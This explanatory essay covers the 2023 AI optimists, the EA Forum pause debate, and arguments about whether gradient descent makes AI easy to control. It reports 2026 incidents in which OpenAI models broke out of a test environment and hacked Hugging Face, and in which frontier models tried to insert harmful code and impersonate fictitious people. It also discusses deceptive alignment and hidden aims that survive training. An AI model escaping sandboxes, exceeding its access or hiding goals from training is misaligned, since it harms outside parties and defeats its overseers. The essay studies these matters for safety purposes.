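# The 2023 AI optimists and the debates over AI pauses and frontier regulation

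## Who the AI optimists were and what the 2023 pause debate was about

The AI optimists were a small group of machine-learning researchers, led by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argued in 2023 that advanced AI would be fairly easy to control and that halting its development would make the world less safe. Many earlier writers on the dangers of AI thought that alignment, the task of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users want, was hard and unsolved. Belrose and Pope knew that literature well and wrote on the same forums, but came to a very different view.

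The AI optimists' case reached a wider audience during a debate about whether to pause AI development through a voluntary or enforced halt to training models above some level of capability or computing power. Governments were also beginning to discuss frontier regulation, which covers rules such as required testing, licences or liability for developers of frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time). A pause is much blunter than any of these rules, though several of the objections to it can apply to them too.

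The group took its name from AI Optimism, a website it launched in November 2023. The name refers only to Belrose, Pope and the people who worked with them. Many other people were hopeful about AI that year, including some who were far better known and had quite different reasons.

### The open letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest language model open to the public, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

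Labs and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Research on existing systems could continue. The signatories also asked for much of what later became frontier regulation: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, and liability for harm caused by AI. Their listed precedents for stopping a technology were human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous), and eugenics.

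Fortune (2023) noted that the signatories did not explain how anyone would verify the halt. They also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4," which mattered because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train the model.

The institute's page lists 31,810 signatures on the letter. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No pause followed. Six months later, The Guardian (2023) reported that Max Tegmark, the physicist who had organised the letter, said executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom" and none of them could stop alone. He had not expected the letter to stop them. In 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. By 2026, over 134,000 people had signed that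 call.

### EleutherAI, shard theory and the people involved

Belrose worked at EleutherAI, a research group that volunteers started on a chat server in 2020 to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. Over the next few years they released a large text dataset called the Pile and several language models with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the numbers a model had learned, then run or modify it. By 2023 EleutherAI had become a non-profit institute, and Belrose led its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. People at EleutherAI did not share a position on pauses. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, had left to start a safety company and became one of the most vocal advocates of halting frontier development.

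Pope was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University. According to the February 2024 profile in the university's *The conscience of AI*, Pope left physics for AI around 2019, worried that the default path "would end up quite poorly for us", but grew less worried while working on methods for understanding how language models classify text. In September 2023 Pope won the $50,000 first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In the winning essay, Pope argued against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new domains while its good behaviour fails to keep up. People who fear that scenario often point to human evolution as a precedent, but Pope argued that what caused it in humans is absent from AI training.

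Pope also told the university that "I and some others" were putting together material to promote their view in the public conversation, so the group did set out to persuade people outside the research forums.

Pope developed shard theory, an account of where values come from, with Alex Turner, another alignment researcher with a doctorate from Oregon State. They set it out on the forum LessWrong in 2022. According to the theory, a learning system, human or artificial, receives rewards in particular situations, and each reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Over time the system acquires many separate influences on its decisions, which Pope and Turner call shards, each active in contexts like the ones that formed it. A small child who has often enjoyed juice acquires a shard that steers towards juice when juice is nearby, while other experiences form a shard that steers towards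 a parent's approval. What people call values are the larger and more settled shards, which the theory describes as bargaining with one another. On this account a trained system need not end up pursuing reward itself, or any single goal, which greatly weakens the older picture of AI as a relentless maximiser of one quantity. The theory does not make alignment easy on its own, because some of the shards could be bad, but it directs researchers to ask which influences a given training process produces rather than what the AI's goal is.

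Turner is connected to the optimists through these ideas. Belrose cited Turner's criticism of an earlier research programme, but Turner did not take part in the September debate, and Belrose and Pope alone wrote the essay that launched the AI Optimism site. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, opposed most kinds of pause, and Belrose sent readers to Barnett's work. Barnett was therefore an ally on that question, though not a member of the group.

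### The debate of September 2023

The two sides held an organised debate on the EA Forum, the online home of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI risk among its main causes. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism invited eleven people to argue over the value of pushing for a pause. His announcement, *Debate series* (2023), describes a format loosely modelled on *Cato Unbound*, an online magazine of essays and replies. The debate opened on 16 September with three posts, by David Manheim on what a pause would involve, by Belrose on its risks, and by Thomas Larsen with a concrete policy proposal. One post was to follow each day, with participants commenting on one another's work. All participants wrote as individuals, not for their employers. West did not expect consensus but hoped the debate would clarify the options.

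The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the closing summary, *Pause For Thought*, on Astral Codex Ten. He reported some agreement about what a successful pause would need. Governments would ban frontier models, such as any trained with more computing power than GPT-4, and either leave smaller ones legal or regulate them. They would enforce the ban at home by tracking high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export those chips and applying ordinary diplomatic pressure. The participants disagreed about almost everything else, including whether such a pause could work, and Alexander sorted them into five positions.

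The open letter had asked for a simple pause of six months, after which work would resume. Nobody in the debate would defend this, although many of them had signed the letter. Alexander's explanation is that the letter was a compromise, and people signed it to signal support for one of the stronger positions behind it. The next big training runs were probably more than six months away, so a pause might have stopped nothing. It might also have let less careful developers catch up, and made progress more sudden when it ended.

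Advocates of a surgical pause would halt AI development shortly before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study. The pause would last slightly less than the lead that careful developers hold over the rest. If China were two years behind, for example, the pause should last just under two years. A single leading lab could do this alone by using up its own lead. Alexander points out a weakness in the plan, which is that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how large the lead is.

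In a regulatory pause, development stops until governments have set up an agency that can examine new frontier models for dangerous capabilities, somewhat as drug regulators examine medicines. Alexander observes that regulators tend to err by blocking too much, which may be worth it if AI can kill everybody but not if the worst it can do is produce spam.

That still leaves a gap if an AI can fool the agency. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training because doing so serves different goals it would pursue later. Anyone who expects this, or who thinks that testing a powerful enough system is itself dangerous, has reason to want a total stop. Alexander thought a stop might gain a few decades at most, since training methods improve and chips get cheaper until almost any computer is enough to train such a system.

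The last position is that there should be no pause, and Alexander names Belrose as its representative. Two other participants, Barnett and Pope, do not fit neatly into these categories.

| Participant | Affiliation | Place in Alexander's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous researcher | A major AI lab | Surgical pause |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | AI Impacts | Supplied technical points for the surgical pause |
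| David Manheim | ALTER | Regulatory pause |
| Thomas Larsen | Center for AI Policy | Regulatory pause |
| Rob Bensinger | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Total stop |
| Holly Elmore | Pause advocate | Total stop, as the background to a case for public campaigning |
| Nora Belrose | EleutherAI | No pause |
| Matthew Barnett | Epoch AI | Against most pauses, open to a licensing system |
| Quintin Pope | Oregon State University | At an angle to the rest: against concentrating AI in a few companies |

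West's list also included Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and an anonymous professor, but Alexander does not assign either of them a position. Pope would have supported rules that helped small labs catch up with large ones, or that limited the use of AI to gather power, but opposed rules that left the technology with a few supposedly safer firms.

Elmore objected to the distinction between a "mere" pause and a regulatory pause. In an email that Alexander printed, Elmore wrote that the distinction came from opponents, and that the people campaigning for a pause mostly wanted a long one, in which alignment research might succeed or regulation might arrive. Manheim similarly concluded that many opponents had been arguing against something supporters were not proposing. Part of the dispute was therefore about which kind of pause was being proposed, and this difficulty affects every argument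 against pausing, including Belrose's.

### What Belrose argued

In "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", Belrose first puts the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium, since governments do not pause most new technologies. Belrose then argues that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe in three ways. Alignment research would get worse because researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. A fast takeoff, a sudden jump in AI capability that leaves little time to notice and correct faults, would become more likely. Capabilities research would move underground or to countries with looser rules.

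Belrose's argument depends heavily on a distinction between ideal and realistic pauses. Belrose grants that one can imagine a worldwide pause that covers chips as well as software and ends gradually. But Belrose expects the pause that real governments might adopt to be national or at best shared among Western allies, to leave chip development alone, and to end in a political scramble. The second and third harms follow largely from those assumptions, but the first would occur even under an ideal pause, because researchers would still lose access to stronger models.

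Belrose later added a note arguing against working towards a better pause, which the arguments so far do not rule out. Belrose wrote that a global pause that achieved its advocates' aims is unlikely ever to exist, and that it would do more harm than good even if it did, because the system needed to enforce it would raise the risk of a permanent world tyranny. For the claim about tyranny, Belrose relied on Barnett's contribution to the debate. The essay also contains an early version of Belrose's "white-box" argument for optimism, that AI is easier to align than people or animals because developers can read and change everything inside it.

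Belrose's essay drew more discussion than anything else in the series. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists 167 comments under it, about twice as many as under the next most discussed essay. Elmore's case for public campaigning got 58 comments but more points from readers, 263 to Belrose's 141. Alexander complained in Astral Codex Ten that most participants posted their manifesto and left, but he made an exception for the comments under Belrose's post. The essay got attention, but Alexander came away from the debate willing to consider a regulatory or surgical pause.

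Manheim said Belrose had changed his mind on one point, convincing him that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values: people who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and people who expected it to go badly were mostly open to evidence that particular systems were safe. This encouraged Manheim, because he expected opinions to converge as evidence arrived. He had also been surprised to meet people who thought AI systems would turn out aligned without any enforced safety measures. A website promoting that view launched soon afterward.

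### The AI Optimism site and the 1% estimate

Belrose and Pope launched AI Optimism in November 2023 with a long essay, "AI is easy to control", which extended the white-box argument to systems smarter than people. Its most quoted claim, as Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, was that the risk of human extinction from AI is about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering" but not the main danger facing the world. Alexander had put the chance of AI destroying the world at around 20% in the debate summary.

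The two figures may not measure the same thing. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on AI modelled on the brain, replied to the essay on 1 December. He liked its tone but doubted the number. The essay is mostly about whether controlling AI is technically easy, and Byrnes pointed out that people can fail to use even an easy solution. Someone might deliberately build an AI that fiercely pursues its own goals, whether to win a war, make money or see what happens. He thought a catastrophic takeover was likely even if control was technically simple.

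Belrose answered that the 1% excluded catastrophes in which people misuse AI. As for rogue systems, Belrose argued that decent people have kept dangerous people more or less in check for thousands of years, so well-behaved AIs should be able to do the same with badly behaved ones. A commenter cited the transatlantic slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans in reply. The historical argument is weak support for a figure as low as 1%, since the wrong people have won for long stretches of history. The exclusion of misuse matters more for policy, because governments that regulate AI have to worry about what people do with it, and a low estimate of the chance that AI escapes control doesn't cover that risk. Pope seems to have agreed that the larger dangers lay in what people do with AI. In the Oregon State profile, Pope put "pure AI doom" below 1% and then talked mostly about censorship,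 centralised power and the possibility of social progress freezing.

### Accelerationists, techno-optimists and the quarrel over a name

By the time the site appeared, a louder online movement called effective accelerationism (e/acc) was already arguing that AI should be developed as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces its public introduction to a May 2022 post by a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos. On 16 October 2023, a month after Belrose's essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which professes a belief in accelerationism and describes "existential risk" as one of the names of a decades-long campaign of demoralisation against technology. Andreessen argues that slowing AI down causes deaths, and that preventing the AI that would have saved those lives is "a form of murder". The manifesto ends with a list of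 more than fifty "patron saints", which begins with Beff Jezos and includes neither Belrose nor Pope.

The AI optimists shared a conclusion and the word "optimist" with these people, but their premises were different. Belrose described sudden jumps in AI capability as very scary and attributed almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to them, so the case against a pause was entirely about safety. If a pause had made such jumps less likely, Belrose's reasoning would have counted in its favour. No similar argument could persuade Andreessen, who treats the category of existential risk as part of the problem. Andreessen also attacks monopolies and regulatory capture, which gives the two sides some common ground on power, but suspicion of monopolies is much older than either side and is no sign that one took it from the other.

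Outsiders still grouped the optimists with e/acc. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2024* (2024), Alexander wrote that the site was like e/acc except that "they've thought about it a lot and sometimes make good arguments". Alexander recommended reading Belrose and Pope, was unsure how far to agree with them, and would have contacted them first to set up a debate between the two sides. The compliment was slightly awkward because, two items earlier, the same post had reported a poll that put e/acc's net favourability with the American public at minus 51%, below Scientology and Satanism.

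Some researchers had another objection to the name, which was that it encouraged division. This came up in the comments on *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a critical response by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, after Belrose mentioned that "the Optimist community" was preparing further posts. A commenter asked Belrose not to invent tribes, writing that most people who had thought seriously about advanced AI did not consider themselves members of an optimist or a pessimist community, and that such a label tends to create the division it describes. Another commenter also disliked the brand but found the request a little disingenuous, because the name was a reaction to existing AI safety communities that were in fact pessimistic. A third pointed out that "optimist" can mean someone who thinks disaster unlikely or someone with a hopeful disposition. The second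 meaning is flattering, which makes the first sound better too.

Belrose defended the word "optimism" that December in a separate exchange with a critic, who had defined it as giving good outcomes more weight than the evidence warrants. According to Belrose's reply, Belrose and Pope used the word simply for a belief that alignment is easy, "along with a couple ethical/political values". Belrose added that AI safety experts are self-selected for pessimism, so being more hopeful than the typical expert was nothing to be embarrassed about. This answers the charge of wishful thinking well enough, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of tribalism, because a belief about alignment combined with political values is already closer to a movement than to a forecast.

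## The claim that safety research needs stronger models than a pause would allow

Belrose's first objection to a pause was that it would make alignment research worse, although supporters wanted one so that the research could catch up. The argument starts from how rarely engineers get a complex system right at the first attempt. Software has bugs, cars have design flaws, and AI systems misbehave. Engineers therefore work in a feedback loop, in which they observe what the system does, decide on a correction, make it, and observe again.

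A pause would leave AI researchers with no model stronger than GPT-4 to use in this loop. Belrose thought people could already align GPT-4 pretty well and had little left to learn from it. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* predicts a research "winter", in which "plausible-sounding-but-false speculations" become orthodoxy because nobody has the evidence to refute them.

Belrose also doubted that alignment research could make much progress while capabilities research was paused. The best-known method for making chatbots helpful and harmless trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Some critics say that methods like this also make models more useful, and so are not really advances in alignment. Belrose took this overlap as a reason for doubt, because if the two kinds of progress are almost inseparable, stopping one will stop much of the other. Belrose added that governments might require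 advance approval for safety research in case it made models more capable, which would slow it down as drug regulation slows medical research.

How much harm would come from doing safety research on weaker models depends on how hard alignment is. When a commenter asked what optimism had to do with pausing, Belrose answered that if alignment is going well, a pause would help less, so its side effects should count for more. The commenter replied that the side effects on alignment shrink too. If alignment is easy, a few years of somewhat worse research do little damage. The argument for needing stronger models is most persuasive to someone who thinks alignment is moderately hard, so that it needs a lot of research but can be solved through testing and correction.

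### Alignment research before GPT-3

Belrose's evidence came from the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. The essay calls this period the last "pause", although nobody had halted anything. Researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy on LessWrong and occasionally ran toy experiments in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward.

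Belrose wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which led the theoretical work, had admitted that its efforts failed completely. Stuart Russell's research on assistance games, begun in 2016, treats a machine as a helper that must work out what its user wants from the user's behaviour. Belrose wrote that researchers now widely saw this research as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning, and pointed to criticism by Alex Turner and a review by Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's.

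Belrose's third target was *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that brought AI risk to a wide audience. Belrose said the book mostly assumed that programmers would write values into an AI by hand and get them wrong, whereas modern systems learn about values from vast amounts of human writing. Belrose thought the early work might even have done harm by leaving researchers with misleading ideas, such as that an AI will rigidly maximise some quantity.

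According to Astral Codex Ten, Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, defended Bostrom, saying that he got some things right and had even described something like the direction that alignment research later took. Bostrom's book discusses value learning, in which an AI learns its values instead of receiving them from a programmer. Its central argument, which does not depend on hand-written values, is that people could build AI much smarter than themselves, that such an AI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that nothing about intelligence guarantees goals that suit humanity.

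Belrose replied that the word "mostly" had allowed for the passages on value learning, and that Bostrom had pictured something closer to Russell's assistance games than to a language model. Alexander summarized the exchange by saying that the book contained some useful theory and some guesses about practice, a few of which were right and most of which now look outdated. This supports much of Belrose's point, since people who could not examine real systems guessed badly about how anyone would build them.

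MIRI's failure is poor evidence about whether the newer, experimental work succeeds, as one commenter under the essay pointed out. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believed, MIRI was likely to fail, and experiments on language models may fail as well.

The comparison with a pause is also inexact. Before 2020 researchers had no general model, whereas under a pause in 2023 they would have kept GPT-4, and the open letter expressly allowed research on existing systems. Belrose partly conceded this, calling the MIRI years a "cautionary tale" and adding that research would not literally return to pure theory, though its quality would fall considerably. The early history is decent evidence that researchers need some capable model to study, but much weaker evidence about what they lose by waiting a year or two for the next one.

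### Why the premise allows a later pause

Someone who believes that stronger models make alignment research more productive can still want a pause, only later. This is the reasoning behind the surgical pause, which would halt development just before AI becomes dangerous. Astral Codex Ten describes the main benefit of a pause as extra research time and the main drawback as letting less careful developers catch up. How far they catch up depends mostly on how long the pause lasts, but the value of the research time also depends on which models researchers have at that point.

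If, hypothetically, a month of safety research on today's models yields one unit of progress and a month on the models of two years from now yields three, then a six-month pause would yield six units now or eighteen units later. The careful developers would give up about the same amount of their lead either way, so they should save their months of pausing for the end.

This calculation does not account for the time research takes or the risk of pausing too late. A three-year research programme cannot fit into a six-month pause, however good the models are, and a developer who waits for the best possible models may wait too long. Alexander reports that supporters of the surgical pause would be very conservative about both its timing and its length. In practice, this means pausing earlier than the calculation suggests, with weaker models. He describes the proposal as less a well-thought-out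 plan than a request to "at least try to be strategic".

The feedback loop is also an argument for going slower. Examining a model closely, choosing a correction and checking that it worked all take time. A lab that starts training a stronger model before finishing these steps cuts the loop short. Belrose relies on this point when arguing that a fast takeoff would be dangerous.

In the comments under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, David Manheim called the supposed need for larger models "suspect" and said it implied that any slowdown would be bad, even one done effectively. But Belrose called slowing AI in general "a more reasonable position" than a moratorium and a bit harder to argue against. In a slowdown, researchers still get stronger models and have more time to work with each one. The premise therefore counts against a long freeze at the level of GPT-4 but in favour of a slower schedule,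 and it is neutral at best about a short halt at a well-chosen moment.

### Which safety results needed newer models

Some of the most important safety findings of 2026 came from models far more capable than GPT-4. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July, two OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to complete tests of their hacking ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, an unreleased research model, did most of the damage.

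OpenAI's investigation found that training likely contributed, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken. They sometimes received a reward after doing so, which can strengthen the habit. Broken tools in a training environment can thus teach a model to break rules, which is a specific problem that developers can fix.

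In a second finding, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Among other things, the models tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and to pose online as people who did not exist. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

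Researchers who had only GPT-4 would have struggled to find either result, because GPT-4 could not carry out long hacking tasks by itself. This is good evidence for Belrose's premise but weaker evidence against pausing, because without these models, only people who intended to build them anyway would have needed to know how they behave when their tools fail.

One of Belrose's critics wrote in 2023 that working with frontier models was probably the most efficient way to gather evidence, but not a safe one, and that slower and safer routes deserved more effort. Three years later, OpenAI got its evidence through a break-in at an outside company. Axios also reports that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. Its researchers had access to the strongest models in the world, but the feedback loop failed at the step of acting on what they saw.

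Other results from the same period did not require such powerful models. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, such as by giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. They found a similar effect in an open-weights model with 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network), which is small by frontier standards. Edward Turner (not the Alex Turner of shard theory), Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, then reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

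In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) reported another surprising discovery made with small models. They gave a model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it produce plain sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers picked up the trait, provided that both had started from the same base model. Most of the experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, and the paper also shows a version of the effect in a tiny network that classifies handwritten digits.

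Most of this work would have been possible under a freeze at GPT-4's level. These studies examine how training shapes behaviour, which researchers can often do on small models with little compute. The 2026 findings concern what a model does once it can attack real systems, which researchers can't observe directly in small models. Both sides face the problem that nobody can be sure a result from a small model will hold in a much larger one until somebody builds the larger one. Belrose's claim therefore looks right about one part of safety research but overstated about the field as a whole.

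### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 two leading labs halted some of their own training for safety reasons. Neither halt matches the moratorium that Belrose argued against, but they give some idea of what safety researchers do while a large training run is on hold.

OpenAI described its halt in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety rules. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while staff did smaller training runs and tests to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

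Staff used the time mostly for security and monitoring. They isolated risky workloads from the internet and from one another, and extended a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a workload needs. OpenAI also began to apply its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company put more computing power into understanding how its systems reason and act.

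The halt delayed some safety research on Astra, OpenAI's newest model, at least for a while, which supports Belrose. Many workloads involving Astra stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work first. But the delay arose because the company's own computers were not secure enough to run the model, and going ahead without a halt would not have solved that.

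The episode can't show much about a long pause, because Astra already existed and researchers could expect to study it within weeks. Also, no one outside the company measured whether alignment research went better or worse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes of pace were "a good first step", but that companies needed to spend the extra time on serious preventive controls, "which still seem to be missing". OpenAI's halt resembled a surgical pause in that a single lab stopped on evidence of a dangerous capability, but it came after the harm had occurred.

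Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. In September, its chief executive had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

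*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months. The feedback-loop argument does not account for this benefit of pausing. Belrose treats access to stronger models as the limit on alignment research. Amodei's decision makes more sense if the limit is the number of skilled people, and if they already have more problems than they have time to fix.

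However, Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues instead for going slowly enough to steer safely. His position is close to the general slowdown that Belrose found harder to argue against.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on LessWrong, where a reader asked whether the lab had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that a fake pause would be egregious and that someone would blow the whistle. Anthropic also kept its smaller-scale research going, which Amodei expects to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

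The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modeled a six-week delay to pretraining with other research continuing. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the model this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The forecasters think the true figure is slightly higher. They expected a longer delay from another step that Anthropic is trying, which is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later in the model.

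These estimates come from a model and measure how much later dangerous AI arrives, not how much safer it is. A hundred people working on security for six weeks may achieve a lot even if the date barely moves. Still, the estimate suggests an awkward trade-off for advocates of pauses. Anthropic's delay hindered alignment researchers little because most research continued, and for the same reason it postponed dangerous AI very little. A pause that postponed it by years would have to stop much more research, and Belrose's worry about researchers stuck with old models would then apply more strongly.

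The 2026 figures also imply that a surgical pause might have to be short. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A single lab that used up its whole lead could stop for a few months, and all the American labs together for a year at most. Lifland and colleagues think making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. They want a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about an international agreement.

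## The claim that AI is easy to control because training can reach everything inside it

A pause of several years makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to need that long. Belrose and Pope thought alignment was fairly easy, and their case depends on this premise more than on any other. A version of this view had surprised David Manheim in the September debate. Belrose and Pope's reasons for it start with how developers train neural networks.

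### How gradient descent works

A neural network is a long calculation that turns a question into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result into an answer. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large language model has billions of them. The weights start out random, so the model's first answers are nonsense.

Training improves the weights a little at a time. Take a toy network that multiplies its input by a single weight, w. The input is 2 and the correct output is 6, so w should be 3, but it starts at 1. The network outputs 2, and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of that error, which is how fast it would change as w increased. Here the slope is −16, so raising w slightly would reduce the error. The training program subtracts 0.05 times the slope from w, which raises w to 1.8 and reduces the squared error to 5.76. The next step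 raises w to 2.28. After enough steps, w gets very close to 3.

Gradient descent does the same with billions of weights at once, and nobody needs to know what any particular weight does. An algorithm called backpropagation works out the slope for every weight, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the error, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the step.

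In pretraining, the error measures how badly the model predicted the next word of a text. In later stages of training the chatbots of 2023, developers trained a second network to predict which answers people would prefer, and used its predictions as the score. Labs have since relied more heavily on reinforcement learning with automated graders, such as programs that run code the model wrote and check whether it passes tests.

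### Having the weights and understanding them

Belrose contrasted training an AI with raising a child or training a dog. Nobody can observe most of what happens in a brain, because scanners show only coarse activity and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of its 86 billion neurons. Parents have to rely on example, reward and punishment, and children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents want. Belrose called these black-box methods, whereas a neural network is a white box because its developers can easily read and change every weight. Most people turn out reasonably decent even though their parents had only crude methods, so Belrose expected much better methods to work on AI.

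In their launch essay for the AI Optimism site, Pope and Belrose also argue that researchers can reset a model's memory and repeat a test as often as they like, so the model can't adapt to them as a person would. Steven Byrnes quotes this point in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Nate Soares of MIRI objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having the weights is very different from understanding what goes on inside the network. He thought access to the weights was a reason for hope, but that interpretability research was too slow. He also argued that people who learned how a network thinks would probably see how to make it much more capable before they saw how to align it. Somebody would then have to hold back capabilities work in the meantime, so on this view access to the weights is itself an argument for a pause.

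Pope replied that Soares had completely misunderstood the point, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. His point was that optimisation acting directly on the weights controls a system better than outside rewards and punishments do, even if the person running the optimisation has no idea how the system works. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* still makes a version of Soares's objection, arguing that automated processes "grow" modern AI systems, whereas people design and write ordinary software. Pope could accept this description and keep the white-box argument, since gradient descent is the automated process in question.

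Byrnes was tired of arguing about the terms and asked everyone to agree on two facts instead. The first is that satisfyingly explaining why a language model answered "apple" and not "banana" might take decades of work, whereas aircraft designers could soon explain why a plane pitches left in thin air. The second is that anyone who trains the model can look at every weight and run gradient descent on all of them, which nobody can do to a mouse, let alone a person. Byrnes thought neither fact alone was enough to make someone optimistic or pessimistic.

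Pope's reply clarifies the argument but also makes it depend heavily on the training score. Gradient descent is very effective at improving a network's score, but this helps alignment only as far as the score measures what people want, and only if a network that scores well in training also behaves well elsewhere.

### Whether secret aims survive training

Belrose wrote that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick, because all of a model's thoughts enter the calculation. If a model secretly planned to kill its users, some of its weights would have to support the plan. Training would almost surely make such a plan less likely, because the plan would not improve people's ratings of the model's answers and gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well. According to the launch essay, training can take apart the circuitry behind the plan and rebuild it "into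 circuits that directly improve performance".

Part of this claim follows from the mathematics of backpropagation, which reaches every weight that affects an answer. However, a weight that makes no difference to the answer on an example has a slope of zero there, so backpropagation doesn't directly adjust a circuit that stays dormant throughout training. This gap is fairly small, because developers often add a penalty that shrinks idle weights, and further training tends to overwrite them.

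Mikhail Samin, another critic, had a more serious objection, about aims that affect how a model behaves in training. In *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, Samin describes a capable model that has an aim unrelated to humanity and understands that it must score well in training to achieve it. The model then scores well because of that aim. Samin expects gradient descent to make the model better at scoring well but leave the aim unchanged, since a smart model with almost any aim could give the same good answers. Nobody knows how to design a training score that removes the weights behind a plan the model might form later.

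Belrose and Samin are describing different cases. Training should gradually remove a hidden plan that contributes nothing to the model's good behaviour. But if the plan produces that behaviour, training strengthens the behaviour, and the score doesn't penalize the plan. Two models that give identical answers to every training question get identical scores, so only the other tendencies of training, such as its bias toward simple solutions, can determine which one results.

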